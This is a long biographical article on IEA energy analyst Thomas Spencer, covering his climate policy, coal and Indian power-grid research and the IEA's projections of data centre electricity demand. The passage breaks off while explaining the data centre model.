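# Thomas Spencer: energy and climate analyst, co-lead of the International Energy Agency's work on energy and AI

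## Education and climate policy work in Paris, to 2017

Thomas Spencer is a senior energy analyst at the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris that publishes energy data, projections and policy advice. He leads the agency's analysis of how energy and artificial intelligence affect each other, according to *Thomas Spencer*, a speaker biography from the telecoms trade show MWC Barcelona. Most people know that work through the IEA's projection, reported by the sustainable-development think tank IISD, that electricity demand from data centres, the buildings that house the servers AI runs on, will more than double by 2030, to 945 terawatt-hours a year. The projection comes from *Energy and AI* (2025), which Spencer and Siddharth Singh coordinated as lead authors under a director, Laura Cozzi, so the figure is the agency's and not his alone.

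A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy. Watts measure power, the rate at which a machine uses or produces energy. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A constant load of 1 GW uses about 8.8 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year, so 945 TWh a year is equivalent to a constant load of about 108 GW.

Spencer worked in climate policy before he worked on energy and AI. He worked first at the Institute for Sustainable Development and International Relations (IDDRI), a policy research institute in Paris, and then at The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI) in New Delhi, before joining the IEA in 2021.

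### Education and posts

According to IDDRI, Spencer earned a bachelor's degree in English literature and philosophy from the University of Western Australia, then a Master of Science in Carbon Management from the University of Edinburgh. His master's focused on energy economics and the public law of climate change, roughly the subjects he worked on for the next decade.

From 2008 he worked with several European research institutes, according to his profile at Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank. His subjects included Russian climate policy and the link between climate policy and energy security in Eastern Europe. European Sources Online, a library catalogue, lists a September 2009 briefing paper on "the Russian surplus" by Anna Korppoo and a Thomas Spencer. The entry gives only his name, but this is probably the same man, since the subject and date fit.

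The dates of Spencer's time in Paris are more certain than his job titles. According to IDDRI, he worked at the institute from 2011 to 2017 and directed its Energy and Climate Change Program from 2013 to 2016. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists him as "Project Director for Climate Policy" from 2011. Green European Journal's *Thomas Spencer* also uses that title, alongside an article from December 2013, while Bruegel lists him as "Programme Director Climate". Most likely, he was promoted from project director to programme director in 2013, and some websites probably never updated their pages.

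Between 2013 and 2015 he also sat on the Franco-Chinese Expert Group on Climate Change. It met three times a year to help both governments prepare for COP21, the United Nations climate conference of December 2015 that produced the Paris Agreement. Biographies from MWC Barcelona and the European Internet Forum (*Speaker profile*) describe him as a member of the French delegation that organised COP21, which IDDRI's biography does not mention. The two use the same sentence, so they count as one statement, and neither explains what he did there. He kept his institute role during the conference. The speaker list for the IEA's *Using Data to Track the Energy Transition* (2015), an event on 11 December, the day before governments adopted the Agreement, gives his position as IDDRI's programme director.

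His last project in Paris was COP21 RIPPLES, a European research project on what the Paris Agreement meant for EU climate policy. IDDRI coordinated its 17 partners from December 2016 to November 2019, according to the Brussels School of Governance. The Atlantic Council says Spencer led the project for "the first few months" and appears to date his move to India to June 2017, so he can have had little to do with its results.

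### The Paris Agreement's cycle of pledges

Much of his writing at IDDRI concerned one mechanism. By 1 October 2015, the deadline ahead of COP21, 147 countries had submitted climate pledges. The count rose to 188 during the conference, and the pledges then covered 98% of the world's emissions. Added together, they fell well short of holding warming below 2°C. Negotiators could not agree to impose larger cuts on anyone, so they built a procedure meant to make the pledges grow. IDDRI (2016) set out its parts in *Judging the Paris Agreement*, and they work as follows:

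1. Each country writes its own pledge, a "nationally determined contribution" (NDC). It must then take domestic measures aimed at meeting the pledge, but it does not break the treaty if it tries and fails. The United States could not have joined on stricter terms.
2. Every country reports on its progress, and technical experts and other governments review the report. There are no penalties.
3. Every five years governments hold a "global stocktake" of how far they have come together.
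4. With that result in hand, each country submits a new pledge, also every five years. It should go further than the last one and represent the country's "highest possible ambition". The first date for revision was 2020.
5. Countries may also publish a long-term strategy, against which anyone can check whether a five-year pledge is on course. The end point is a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of this century.

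Publicity and repetition are the procedure's only means of enforcement. A government that offers too little has to do so in public, on a known date, alongside every other government's offer, and it faces the same comparison again five years later.

In *Judging the Paris Agreement*, Alexandra Deprez and Spencer compared the adopted text, article by article, with ten criteria that IDDRI had published the month before the conference. (Deprez is listed first on the title page, but IDDRI's website lists Spencer first.) They concluded that the Agreement had succeeded. They found that it met four of their five requirements for the pledge cycle: an early first revision, a new pledge every five years, the stocktake and the long-term strategies. The fifth was an explicit link between the cycle and the 2°C limit, which they thought the text left too loose. They also criticised the Agreement's vague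 treatment of companies and cities. On "loss and damage", the harm that no adaptation can prevent, the text went further than they had expected, in exchange for a clause that rules out liability and compensation.

The brief is a useful but friendly reading of the treaty. IDDRI had chosen criteria that it considered politically feasible, and it was assessing an outcome it had worked for. That January, Spencer had published a blog post titled "IDDRI influential in shaping key elements of the Paris Agreement", and ten years on IDDRI still described itself as "involved in the design" of the treaty. The brief also could not test whether countries would raise their pledges when the time came, which matters most. The authors thought it plausible that the Agreement would enter into force before 2020, and it did so in November 2016.

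### China's emissions peak

A cycle of rising pledges does little if countries promise only what would have happened anyway. China, the largest emitter, had promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. In *Models of China's future emissions have got it wrong*, an article from the time of COP21, Green and Spencer argued that the models had missed a shift already under way in China's economy. Most modelling studies had implied that meeting the pledge would take profound policy changes.

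Spencer developed the argument in two pieces with the same title. In a short blog post in March 2016, *The Chinese Emissions Peak*, Spencer and Wang (2016) pointed out that China's new five-year target would cut its emissions per unit of GDP by more than 50% between 2005 and 2020, compared with the 40–45% it had promised. The second piece, *Chinese emissions peak* (Spencer, Colombier et al., 2016), was a full working paper published in July, with Spencer as first of five authors. It treated an early peak as likely and examined what would cause it.

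The method was deliberately simple. Emissions equal GDP, times the energy used per unit of GDP, times the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. The authors chose growth rates for each factor and ran them forward from 2015, when China emitted 8,948 million tonnes. Four scenarios came out:

- In "strong growth", the economy expands by 6.5% a year to 2020 and by about 5.2% a year after that. Emissions peak just before 2030 and stand at about 10,700 million tonnes in that year.
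- In "hard landing", the government props up investment until 2020 and growth then drops to about 4%. Emissions reach about 9,900 million tonnes in 2030, lower than under strong growth, but only because the country is poorer.
- In "economic reform", China closes surplus steel mills and power plants early. Growth dips and recovers, and energy use per unit of GDP falls by 4.5% a year to 2020. The paper's inputs multiply out to roughly 9,500 million tonnes in 2030.
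- The last scenario adds stronger climate policy to those reforms and ends lower still.

The title includes "not when, but how" because a peak that comes from a slump leaves the old factories standing, which makes deep cuts harder afterwards.

The authors then checked the reform scenario from the bottom up. They projected energy use in buildings, transport and industry separately, mostly by extending China's trends and comparing them with those of Japan and South Korea, and arrived at 9,692 million tonnes. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they took GDP and population from the reform scenario and used practically the same figure for carbon per unit of energy. The check really tested only energy use per unit of GDP, which depends heavily on an assumption that industry's share of the economy would fall from 42.7% in 2014 to 34.1% in 2030. The authors acknowledged most of this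 and called the exercise a back-of-the-envelope test.

The 2016 paper's timing has held up. A 2024 chapter in the Wilson Center's *China's Carbon Triangle* concluded that China's emissions had probably peaked in 2023 or would do so in 2024. Like the 2016 paper, it discussed overbuilding, steel and cement at length. But the paper was too optimistic about the level of emissions, which began to climb again soon after it appeared and by 2023 had passed 11 billion tonnes, above all four of its scenarios. The restructuring seems to have come years later than in the reform scenario, and after much more construction.

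### US shale gas

Spencer had used the same sort of open arithmetic two years earlier in *Unconventional wisdom* (Spencer, Sartor and Mathieu, 2014), which examined how much the shale gas boom had done for the American economy and whether Europe could repeat it. The question worried European governments at the time. Fracking and horizontal drilling had raised US gas production by more than 30% between 2005 and 2012, and American gas had become far cheaper than European gas. Some industrialists wanted the EU to rethink its climate goals and drill for shale gas itself.

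For their main estimate, they assumed that without shale gas, American gas would have cost as much as European gas. That made it $7.20 per million British thermal units more expensive in 2015, with the gap narrowing to $4 by 2026. They multiplied the gap by the amount of gas Americans were expected to burn, counted 90% of the saving as a gain to the economy, and divided by GDP. On the study's figures, the gain starts at about 1% of GDP and shrinks, averaging 0.575% to 2040. Lower oil imports added 0.26%. The total, about 0.84%, is a one-time increase in the level of GDP over two decades, not a lasting increase in its growth rate. They called it an optimistic upper estimate. A modelling comparison at Stanford University had put the effect of the gas alone at a similar 0.46%.

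The boom also added spending during the recession, worth at most 0.88% of GDP, when the economy was running about 5% below capacity. It did little for American manufacturing as a whole, because the industries for which gas is a large cost made up only about 1.2% of GDP. Petrochemicals and fertiliser gained a lot, but most other industries were barely affected. Europe's shale is deeper and less explored, and its land is more crowded, so the authors expected shale gas to meet only 3–10% of European demand by 2030–35, too little to move prices. They left out local pollution and methane leaks, so the study doesn't show whether shale gas is good for the climate.

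The study's scepticism about shale gas production in Europe was right and, if anything, too mild, since no EU country went on to produce shale gas commercially. The study also predicted that shale would affect Europe mainly through the world gas market, and after Russia cut its pipeline deliveries in 2022, American gas shipped by sea replaced much of the lost supply. That crisis also pushed European gas prices much further above American ones than the study had allowed for, so its GDP figure, which depends on that gap, looks low for those years.

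The energy forecasts were less accurate. The authors based them on official US projections, in which the country remained a large oil importer in every case and its emissions stayed flat to 2040 without new policies. By 2020 the United States was exporting more oil and oil products than it imported, although it was still a net importer of crude. The authors had also argued that cheap gas alone would not push existing coal plants out of the market. Coal supplied about 40% of American electricity when they wrote, and less than a fifth ten years later. Gas replaced most of the lost coal power. Wind and solar also contributed, having become far cheaper than almost anyone had projected in 2014.

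## Modelling India's power system at TERI, 2017 to 2021

Spencer joined TERI in 2017 as a Fellow. According to the Atlantic Council, he worked there on the shift of India's power sector towards renewables. According to IDDRI, he also coordinated TERI's flagship programme, the Energy Transitions Commission India (ETC India). TERI launched it in 2018 as a forum for investors, energy companies, heavy power users and researchers. It was the first such commission for a single country, according to TERI's *India can achieve 30% of variable renewable energy generation by 2030*.

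Coal supplied 76% of India's electricity in 2017. The government wanted 175 GW of renewable capacity by 2022 and later proposed 450 GW by 2030. In India, Spencer mostly studied whether the grid could absorb that much, and what would happen to coal if it did.

### How a power-system model works

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. A power-system model calculates which plants must run each hour to keep them matched. The modeller enters electricity demand for each hour of a year, then subtracts the expected wind and solar output, usually estimated from weather records. The remainder is the net load, which other plants, storage or flexible customers have to cover. The computer searches for the cheapest way to cover it within the physical limits of the equipment. Some models also calculate which plants to build.

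On a hypothetical day, midday demand is 180 GW and renewables produce 90 GW, so the net load is 90 GW. In the evening demand is 190 GW, but the sun has set and renewables produce only 10 GW, so the net load is 180 GW. The other plants must double their output within a few hours.

Now suppose that those plants all burn coal and that none can run below 55% of its capacity without shutting down. To have 180 GW ready for the evening, the operator must keep at least 99 GW running at midday, 9 GW more than the grid needs. The operator can either discard 9 GW of wind and solar power, which engineers call curtailment, or shut down some coal units in the morning and restart them in the afternoon. If the plants could turn down to 40%, the minimum would be 72 GW, below the 90 GW the grid needs at midday. Batteries also help, because charging them raises the midday net load and discharging them lowers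 the evening net load.

### The future of coal

In *Coal Transition in India* (2018), Spencer, Pachouri and two colleagues at TERI asked how far India could move away from coal in the next 10 to 15 years, and how that would affect coal miners. They combined statistics on mining, wages, trade and fuel prices with TERI's cost estimates. Spencer was the first author, and the German environment ministry financed the paper.

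New solar and wind power each cost about 2.9 rupees per kilowatt-hour in 2017, averaged over a plant's life. Power from a new coal plant cost 3.64 rupees at the mouth of a mine and 4.97 elsewhere, largely because of rail freight. For between a quarter and half of the existing coal fleet, fuel and other running costs alone were about equal to, or higher than, the full cost of new renewables. Replacing those plants would therefore save money even if electricity buyers kept paying the plants' fixed charges.

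Average cost understates the full cost of solar power, though. Solar panels all produce at the same hours, so the grid has less need for each new one, and the plants that cover the night must recover their fixed costs over fewer hours of operation. Nobody had studied this additional cost thoroughly for India, so the authors used an international estimate that it adds 30–50% once solar's share reaches 15%. That raised the projected cost of solar in 2025 from 2.42 rupees to between 3.15 and 3.63, still below the 4.26 they expected for mine-mouth coal. Spencer, Rodrigues and colleagues later studied these costs with a model specific to India in *A Model-Based Assessment of Variable Renewable Grid Integration Costs in India* (2021).

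For coal demand they ran three scenarios, each with grid consumption growing by about 6% a year to 2,040 TWh in 2030:

- In "current trajectory", coal capacity keeps growing through the 2020s and renewables fall slightly short of government targets.
- In "current policy", both follow the official plan, which had 238 GW of coal and 275 GW of renewables by 2027.
- In "high renewables", India finishes the coal plants under construction and builds no more, and renewables overtake the targets.

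In the three scenarios, grid power stations burn between 816 and 929 million tonnes of coal in 2030. Their consumption peaks only under high renewables, in about 2028. Even then, factories could keep India's total coal use rising. The authors projected that coal for factories' own power plants would more than double to 242 million tonnes, and coal burned directly in steel and cement works would nearly triple to 298 million. *Exploring Electricity Supply-Mix Scenarios to 2030* (Pachouri, Spencer and Renjith, 2019) used the same three scenarios and added a first "stress test" of the grid's flexibility.

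The authors expected little effect on jobs nationally. They projected that coal mining would lose up to 40,000 jobs or gain up to 79,000 by 2030, while 45 million people would enter the labour market in the six main coal states alone. The effect could be much larger locally, since mining made up 26% of the economy of Dhanbad, a coal district in the state of Jharkhand.

The coal projection now looks low. By 2024 India's power stations were already burning more than 800 million tonnes a year, about the bottom of the projected range for 2030. The paper's cost projections for solar with batteries were much too high, at 8.11 rupees per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and 6.34 in 2030 with three hours of storage. In December 2024 an Indian auction for solar with about two hours of storage cleared at roughly 3.5 rupees.

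### A grid with one-third wind and solar

The 2018 paper left open whether the grid could physically cope. Spencer, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Renewable Power Pathways* by adapting PyPSA, an open-source model from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, to India. Their version divides the country into 23 areas joined by transmission lines, includes 529 coal units and 80 gas units, and covers every hour from April 2030 to March 2031. In the model, a coal unit normally cannot run below 55% of capacity, and it must stay on for at least four hours after starting and off for at least six after stopping. Random breakdowns typically keep 4–5% of the coal fleet out of action.

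The authors took the fleet of power plants from official plans, so the model minimised the cost of running the plants but did not choose which ones to build. They compared two fleets, each with 238 GW of coal capacity and each serving 2,260 TWh of demand. Wind and solar supply 26% of electricity in the baseline case and 32% in the high-renewables case. Coal's share falls from 73% in 2018 to 57% in the baseline case and 51% in the high-renewables case. Electricity costs practically the same in both, at 4.80 rupees per kilowatt-hour in the baseline case and 4.83 in the high-renewables case, which adds 0.26 rupees of fixed costs but saves 0.23 rupees on fuel and other running costs.

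At the launch in July 2020, TERI announced that India could integrate more than 30% wind and solar without raising the total cost of its electricity system (TERI's *India to have 60% power capacity from renewable energy by 2030*). The model's results support this, but the comparison is with a case that already had 26%. The costs also leave out transmission lines and the extra fuel that coal plants burn per unit of electricity when they run at part load. Both omissions probably favour the high-renewables case. The power sector's carbon dioxide emissions rise in both cases, ending up 3–17% higher, because demand grows so much.

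The results on flexibility are more useful because they come from changing one thing at a time. With high renewables and no extra measures, the grid wastes 4.0% of its wind and solar output. Unlimited transmission lowers this only to 3.9%. Letting many of the coal plants turn down to 40% cuts the waste to 1.9%, and 60 GW of two-hour batteries cuts it to under 0.2%. So the main obstacle, as in the invented day above, is that coal plants cannot turn down far enough at noon and still be ready for the evening.

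April is the worst month, when evening demand is high but the monsoon has not yet brought more wind and hydropower. That month, about 16 GW of coal plants have to stop and restart at least four times a week. On more than half the days of the year, the coal fleet must at some point raise its output by over 500 MW a minute. Batteries reduce that to 32% of days. The authors called for a national programme to make the grid more flexible and concluded that India needed no coal plants beyond those already in the pipeline.

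India has since built far more solar than wind. The table compares the study's capacities with the official 2023 plan, as it appears in TERI's *Decarbonizing India electricity sector towards Net Zero*, and with India's actual capacity at the end of 2025.

| | Solar (GW) | Wind (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, actual | 35 | 38 |
| End of 2025, actual | about 135 | about 54 |
| 2030, baseline case | 189 | 129 |
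| 2030, high-renewables case | 229 | 169 |
| 2030, official plan of 2023 | 293 | 100 |

In 2025 India added about 38 GW of solar and 6 GW of wind. At that pace solar will pass the high-renewables case in 2028, but wind would need about 15 GW a year to reach even the baseline. The official plan has nearly the same total as the high-renewables case but a very different split between solar and wind. Wind also blows at night and is strongest in the monsoon, so a grid with less wind and more solar has a deeper trough in net load at noon and a steeper climb at dusk. The study therefore probably understated how much storage India would need, although storage has become much cheaper. The government took the opposite course on coal, later planning at least 80 GW of new plants by 2032.

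The study's demand forecasts predated the COVID-19 pandemic. Spencer followed them with *Bending the Curve*, which gave forecasts to 2025 that accounted for the pandemic. TERI's *Energy Transitions* lists it under his name alone.

### What one more kilowatt-hour emits

A government that wants to promote electric cars needs to know how much pollution the extra electricity demand will cause. The marginal emission factor measures this as the change in emissions per unit of a small change in demand. A grid's average emissions can be misleading. Suppose a grid gets half its power from solar panels and half from coal plants that emit 1 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its average is 0.5 kg per kilowatt-hour, but its marginal emission factor is 1 kg, because the panels are already producing all they can and any extra power comes from coal.

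*Current and Future Estimates of Marginal Emission Factors for Indian Power Generation* (Sengupta, Spencer and colleagues, 2022) estimated these factors state by state for carbon dioxide and three air pollutants. Spencer was second of eight authors, and the paper came out after he had left TERI. It used both simplified and full models of how plants respond to demand. The full model was probably TERI's, since four of that model's five authors also worked on the paper and both use the same future year. The think tank ORF America summarised the paper under the title *Emissions from Indian Power Generation*.

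For 2017–18, the carbon dioxide factor differed between states by roughly a thousandfold. The time of day made little difference, because in more than half the states coal was likely to meet a change in demand more than half the time. If India roughly meets its targets, the median state's factor halves by 2030–31, but it then varies by up to two times between seasons and up to four times within a day. A car that charges at noon could then cause much less pollution than one that charges in the evening. CSEP, a think tank in New Delhi, has since applied similar reasoning to hydrogen production, which draws mostly solar power at 2 pm and mostly coal power at 8 pm.

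These factors hold only for small changes. Millions of new air conditioners would lead companies to build new plants, and the emissions would then depend on which plants they built.

### Why global emissions paused and then rose

While he was at TERI, Spencer and two former colleagues in Paris also wrote *Neither euphoria nor despair* (Spencer, Robiou du Pont and Colombier, 2019). The study argued that recent trends in global carbon dioxide emissions from energy were weak evidence of whether climate policy was working. Emissions had been flat or falling slightly between 2013 and 2016, which many people took as a sign that it was, and then rose to a record 32.8 billion tonnes in 2018.

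For electricity, they analysed past emissions using the kind of multiplication that Spencer had used to project China's emissions in 2016. This time they multiplied four factors: GDP, electricity used per unit of GDP, the share of that electricity generated from fossil fuels, and the carbon dioxide released per unit of fossil-fuelled electricity. They then split each change in emissions among the four factors.

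The causes are hard to separate because they act together. Suppose emissions rise from 1,000 to 1,070 million tonnes while the economy grows by 10% and emissions per unit of GDP fall by 2.7%. Taken separately, the two changes give +100 and −27, which add up to 73, not 70. The study cites a 2005 guide by the energy economist B. W. Ang, whose method uses logarithms to remove the gap. It divides the total change by the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial emissions, 70 / ln(1.07), which gives about 1,035, and then multiplies this by the logarithm of each cause's ratio. Growth contributes 1,035 × ln(1.10) = +98.6 and cleaner output contributes −28.6, which add up to exactly 70.

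Between 2013 and 2018, annual power-sector emissions rose by 368 million tonnes in China and 194 million in India, and fell by 282 million in the United States and 202 million in the European Union. Across the four, cleaner fossil-fuelled generation avoided 753 million tonnes, and a larger share of zero-carbon power avoided 590 million. Fossil-fuelled generation became cleaner in the United States because shale gas replaced coal, and in India because coal plants became more efficient. India's wind, solar and other new renewables grew from 5.1% to 9.3% of generation, but hydropower and nuclear lost share, partly because of droughts in 2014 and 2015.

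China accounted for much of the pause. Official figures showed its industry growing steadily while its energy use shrank, which would have required extraordinary gains in efficiency. Spencer and his co-authors thought it more likely that industry had slumped and the official figures did not reflect it. Steel and cement output had fallen for long stretches. A shift towards lighter industry could not explain the gap, since energy-intensive sectors' share of industrial sales had fallen only from 25% to 24%. Energy prices could not explain it either, since they had dropped, which should have discouraged saving energy. With a lower estimate of Chinese growth, the world's energy use per unit of GDP fell by about 1.9% a year in 2014–16 instead of 2.4%. Limiting warming to 2°C would require a fall of about 3% a year. Spencer's 2016 papers had been more optimistic about China, treating an early emissions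 peak as likely.

The authors called the global energy transition "slow, superficial and scattered". "Superficial" is a little harsh, since they credited part of Europe's switch from coal to gas to its carbon price, which is a climate policy. Their method sorts changes by arithmetic and can't identify which policies caused them. But they were right to warn against reading too much into a year or two. Emissions stayed flat in 2019, which the IEA's *Defying expectations of a rise, global carbon dioxide emissions flatlined in 2019* attributed partly to mild weather and slower growth in some emerging economies. Emissions fell in 2020 during the pandemic, then climbed to new records.

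## From coal to data centres at the IEA, 2021 to 2024

Spencer joined the IEA's Energy Modelling Office in March 2021. For his first three years there, his credited work was mostly on climate and coal.

His job titles barely reflect that work. *What the data centre and AI boom could mean for the energy sector* (Spencer and Singh, 2024), a commentary dated 18 October 2024, lists him as a "Power Sector Modeller". He still had that title in spring 2025, when he discussed the new *Energy and AI* report on the IEA's *Everything Energy* podcast. By December 2025 he was a "Senior Energy Analyst", according to *The energy industry needs to understand more about compute* (Bart, 2025), an article on the Dutch news site IO+. MWC Barcelona also uses that title. The change may have been a promotion, though nobody has published a date for one, and he may have held both titles at once.

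The IEA's main publication is the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly set of scenarios for global energy supply and demand. The credits for the 2022 and 2023 editions list Spencer as one of six people who led the modelling and analytical teams. He led the climate and environment team, and Brent Wanner led the power team. Cozzi and Tim Gould, the chief energy economist, designed and directed both editions.

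*World Energy Outlook 2024* (IEA, 2024) named only three team leaders and listed Spencer as a contributor on China, which he had studied in Paris. He was working on AI by then, so this was probably not a demotion. *World Energy Outlook-2025* (Bouckaert, McGlade and colleagues, 2025) listed him first among eight "other main authors", with the other seven in alphabetical order.

He may also have worked on the IEA's *CO2 Emissions in 2023* (2024), which was in his field, but the agency's web page for it names no authors. Emissions rose by 410 million tonnes in 2023 to a record 37.4 billion. Droughts that cut hydropower caused about 170 million tonnes of the increase, so part of it was temporary.

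### Closing coal plants early

Spencer's most prominent credit from these years is for *Coal in Net Zero Transitions*, a 2022 IEA special report. The agency listed him first among eight principal authors, for "coal transitions". The list is not alphabetical, so he probably did a large share of the work. But others covered power, industry and investment, and Cozzi and Gould again directed the study.

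The world then had about 9,000 coal power plants, with a combined capacity of 2,185 GW. Plants in Asia's developing economies were less than 15 years old on average, compared with more than 40 in North America. If the world's existing plants ran at typical rates for typical lifetimes, they would emit another 330 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than all coal plants had emitted up to then.

Owners keep young coal plants open partly because they have not yet recovered their investment. More than $1 trillion was still outstanding, and owners outside China paid an average of about 7% a year for capital from lenders and shareholders. The IEA calculated that refinancing the plants at a rate three percentage points lower would let owners recover their money sooner. A third of the world's coal fleet could then close or change its role within ten years.

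Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and earns $100 million a year after running costs. At a 7% return, $70 million of the first year's earnings goes to the investors' return and $30 million pays down the investment, so the owner needs almost 18 years to recover it. At 4%, $40 million goes to the return in the first year, and the owner recovers the investment in 13 years.

Cheaper capital does not close a plant by itself, though. An owner who has recovered the investment can keep running the plant at a profit, so the funder would have to make closure a condition. Someone also has to accept the lower return. Long contracts also protect many plants, including about half of Viet Nam's fleet, from competition.

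In the agency's Announced Pledges Scenario, which assumes that governments meet all their climate pledges on time, running coal plants less provides 60% of the emissions savings and early retirement 33%. Plants that run less can still supply power when the grid is short. Spencer's team at TERI had also found that more flexible coal plants would make room for solar power in India. Even in the Announced Pledges Scenario, coal-fired generation in India and Indonesia grows until the early 2030s. For India, that is a few years longer than in the most optimistic scenario of his 2018 paper.

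*Accelerating Just Transitions for the Coal Sector* (Arsalane, de Bienassis and colleagues, 2024) updated the study at the request of Japan's G7 presidency. Spencer was one of nine principal authors, this time for "climate and environment". They are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate how much each contributed.

The update projected that coal jobs worldwide would fall from 7.8 million to 5.6 million by 2030 if governments kept their pledges. Falling coal production would account for just over half of the loss, and mechanisation and other productivity gains for the rest, about a million jobs. Many of those million jobs would probably go whatever governments did about the climate. At the end of 2023, policies such as income support and retraining covered only 14% of coal workers in coal-dependent countries, up from about 4% a year earlier. World coal demand was still growing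 when the authors wrote, so production jobs may last longer than they projected.

### The October 2024 commentary

The IEA had published projections of data centres' electricity use in a 2017 special report on digitalisation. In 2024 it set up a dedicated programme, "Energy for AI and AI for Energy", according to the IEA's *Chair's Summary of the High-Level Roundtable on Energy & AI*. "Energy for AI" refers to supplying data centres with power, and "AI for Energy" to using AI in the energy industry. The earliest public sign of Spencer's part in this work is the October 2024 commentary.

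Spencer and Singh began by noting that annual spending on building data centres in the United States had doubled in two years. In 2023, Google, Microsoft and Amazon together invested more than the US oil and gas industry. Many people expected electricity demand to surge as a result.

The authors argued that the global effect would be modest. Data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity, roughly half as much as household computers, phones and televisions. An average data centre draws 5–10 MW, while a large one draws 100 MW or more and uses as much electricity in a year as 350,000 to 400,000 electric cars. By the same comparison, the 17 million electric cars that drivers were about to buy in 2024 alone would use as much as about 45 large data centres.

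They then compared data centres with other sources of growth in electricity demand. In the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which reflects existing policies and trends, world electricity demand grows by 6,750 TWh by 2030, more than the United States and the European Union together used at the time. Economic growth, electric vehicles, air conditioning and electricity-intensive manufacturing all contribute more to this growth than data centres do.

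The commentary gives no figure for data centres' share, but it must have been small. According to IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2024*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, the agency expected home air conditioning to need an extra 700 TWh by 2035, more than three times the extra demand from data centres. Data centres would therefore need less than about 235 TWh extra, or 3.5% of the 6,750 TWh even if all of it came by 2030. The agency revised its forecasts for total demand by more than that, raising the one for 2035 by 6% in a single year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *IEA global data center electricity consumption to increase significantly*.

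The argument has held up better than the projection behind it. Six months later, *Energy and AI* projected that data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030, about 530 TWh more than in 2024. That increase is more than double the earlier figure, but only about 8% of 6,750 TWh. In 2025 demand from data centres grew by 17%, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres added roughly 70 TWh that year, almost a third of the increase the agency had earlier expected by 2035.

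The authors expected data centres to cause more trouble locally. Data centres used 2–4% of electricity in large economies such as the United States, China and the European Union, but more than 10% in at least five American states and over 20% in Ireland. A big data centre can draw as much power as a steel mill with an electric arc furnace, and data centres are more likely than steel mills to be close together.

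Spencer and Singh used an index to compare how tightly different kinds of sites cluster. It is based on the ratio of the average distance between each site and its nearest neighbour of the same kind to the average expected if the sites were scattered at random. For example, 100 sites scattered at random over a million square kilometres would on average be about 50 km from their nearest neighbours. If the actual average is 10 km, the ratio is 0.2. The index is essentially the inverse of this ratio, so a higher value means tighter clustering. It ignores the size of each site, so it measures crowding and not the load on any particular power line.

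Developers can build a data centre much faster than grid companies can usually add lines and power plants, which adds to the problem. Some places had already paused new contracts because too many developers had applied, and the authors warned that rising demand could make it harder for the most affected regions to meet their climate targets. This was the most useful part of the commentary, because data centres' small share of world demand is almost no guide to whether a local grid company can connect its next customer.

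The authors then named four things that nobody yet understood well enough:

1. **How people will use AI.** Households seemed to be taking it up faster than earlier digital technologies, but demand depends on what they do with it. Generating video takes far more energy than generating text. Investment also depends on whether AI proves profitable.
2. **How much more efficient computing will become.** The efficiency of AI chips had doubled every two and a half to three years, and a modern chip used 99% less power than a 2008 model for the same calculations. Data centre operators, however, published little about their actual energy use.
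3. **What will physically limit growth.** Good data on planned data centres were scarce. Shortages of chips, power plants or grid connections could all slow construction.
4. **What AI will do for the energy sector.** It might speed up the invention of clean technologies, help grids absorb more renewables or make electrification in poorer countries more profitable. Nobody knew how large these effects would be.

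If chips' efficiency doubles every two and a half to three years, they do about 26–32% more computing per unit of electricity each year. If the amount of computing grew more slowly than that, and operators replaced their chips promptly, the chips' electricity use would fall. Demand therefore depends on how fast computing grows relative to efficiency, and a small error in either growth rate makes a large difference after several years.

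### The conference and Spencer's route to the AI work

The commentary also announced a conference and a special report on energy and AI, the latter due in the first half of 2025. The agency planned the conference partly to inform the report, according to the IEA's *Global Conference on Energy & AI*. The conference took place at the agency's Paris headquarters on 4 and 5 December 2024. On the first day, experts from government, industry and research met for sessions on AI in energy supply and use. On the second day, Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, chaired an invitation-only roundtable for senior figures from governments and companies.

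About 300 people took part in the conference, according to *IEA's first major Energy & AI Global Conference*, Climate Action's republication of the agency's announcement. The IEA later put attendance at more than 500, which may include students who came to a fair during the event.

No source describes how or when Spencer came to co-lead this work. The IEA names no staff in its short history of the programme. He and Singh were writing about the subject by October 2024 and were lead authors on the special report by April 2025.

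His experience with power systems is an obvious possible reason. At TERI he had modelled whether a grid could meet demand hour by hour, and a cluster of data centres adds a large new demand. But this is an inference, and his credits at the IEA give it only modest support, since the agency already had a power team under Wanner and its reports had credited Spencer for climate, coal and China.

His work on the coal report may have counted for at least as much. Like *Energy and AI*, it was a special report that drew on several of the agency's teams, and he was its first-named author. Spencer and Singh coordinated *Energy and AI*, while Davide D'Ambrosio and Vincent Jacamon led its analysis of data centre demand. That division of labour suggests that the agency wanted Spencer at least as much to coordinate the work as to build the models.

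## The energy and AI reports, and what Spencer says about them

Cozzi directed both of the IEA's reports on energy and AI, with Spencer and Singh as lead authors. Spencer and Singh seem to have equal standing, since The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* calls Singh co-lead of the report and of the agency's wider work on the subject. Wanner led the analysis of electricity supply, and D'Ambrosio and Jacamon led the work on the data centre model that produced the reports' best-known numbers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed the model's basic method over about two decades.

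### How the model works

Few governments make operators report how much electricity their data centres use, so nobody has measured the world total. For the IEA's *Energy and AI*, the modellers estimated it from the equipment that manufacturers ship:

1. They start with the number of servers shipped each year. The main source is IDC, a market research firm whose projections ran to 2028, and they compared its figures with those of other analysts.
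2. They add up the shipments still in service, which depends on how long servers last. This gives the stock in use. They estimate storage drives and network equipment separately.
3. They calculate the average power of a server as P(idle) + u × (P(max) − P(idle)), where u is utilisation, the share of its capacity in use. A modern server still draws about 35% of its rated power when idle. Utilisation is below 20% in the less efficient "enterprise" data centres, which companies run for themselves, and up to 50% in "hyperscale" ones, the huge sites of firms such as Google and Amazon.
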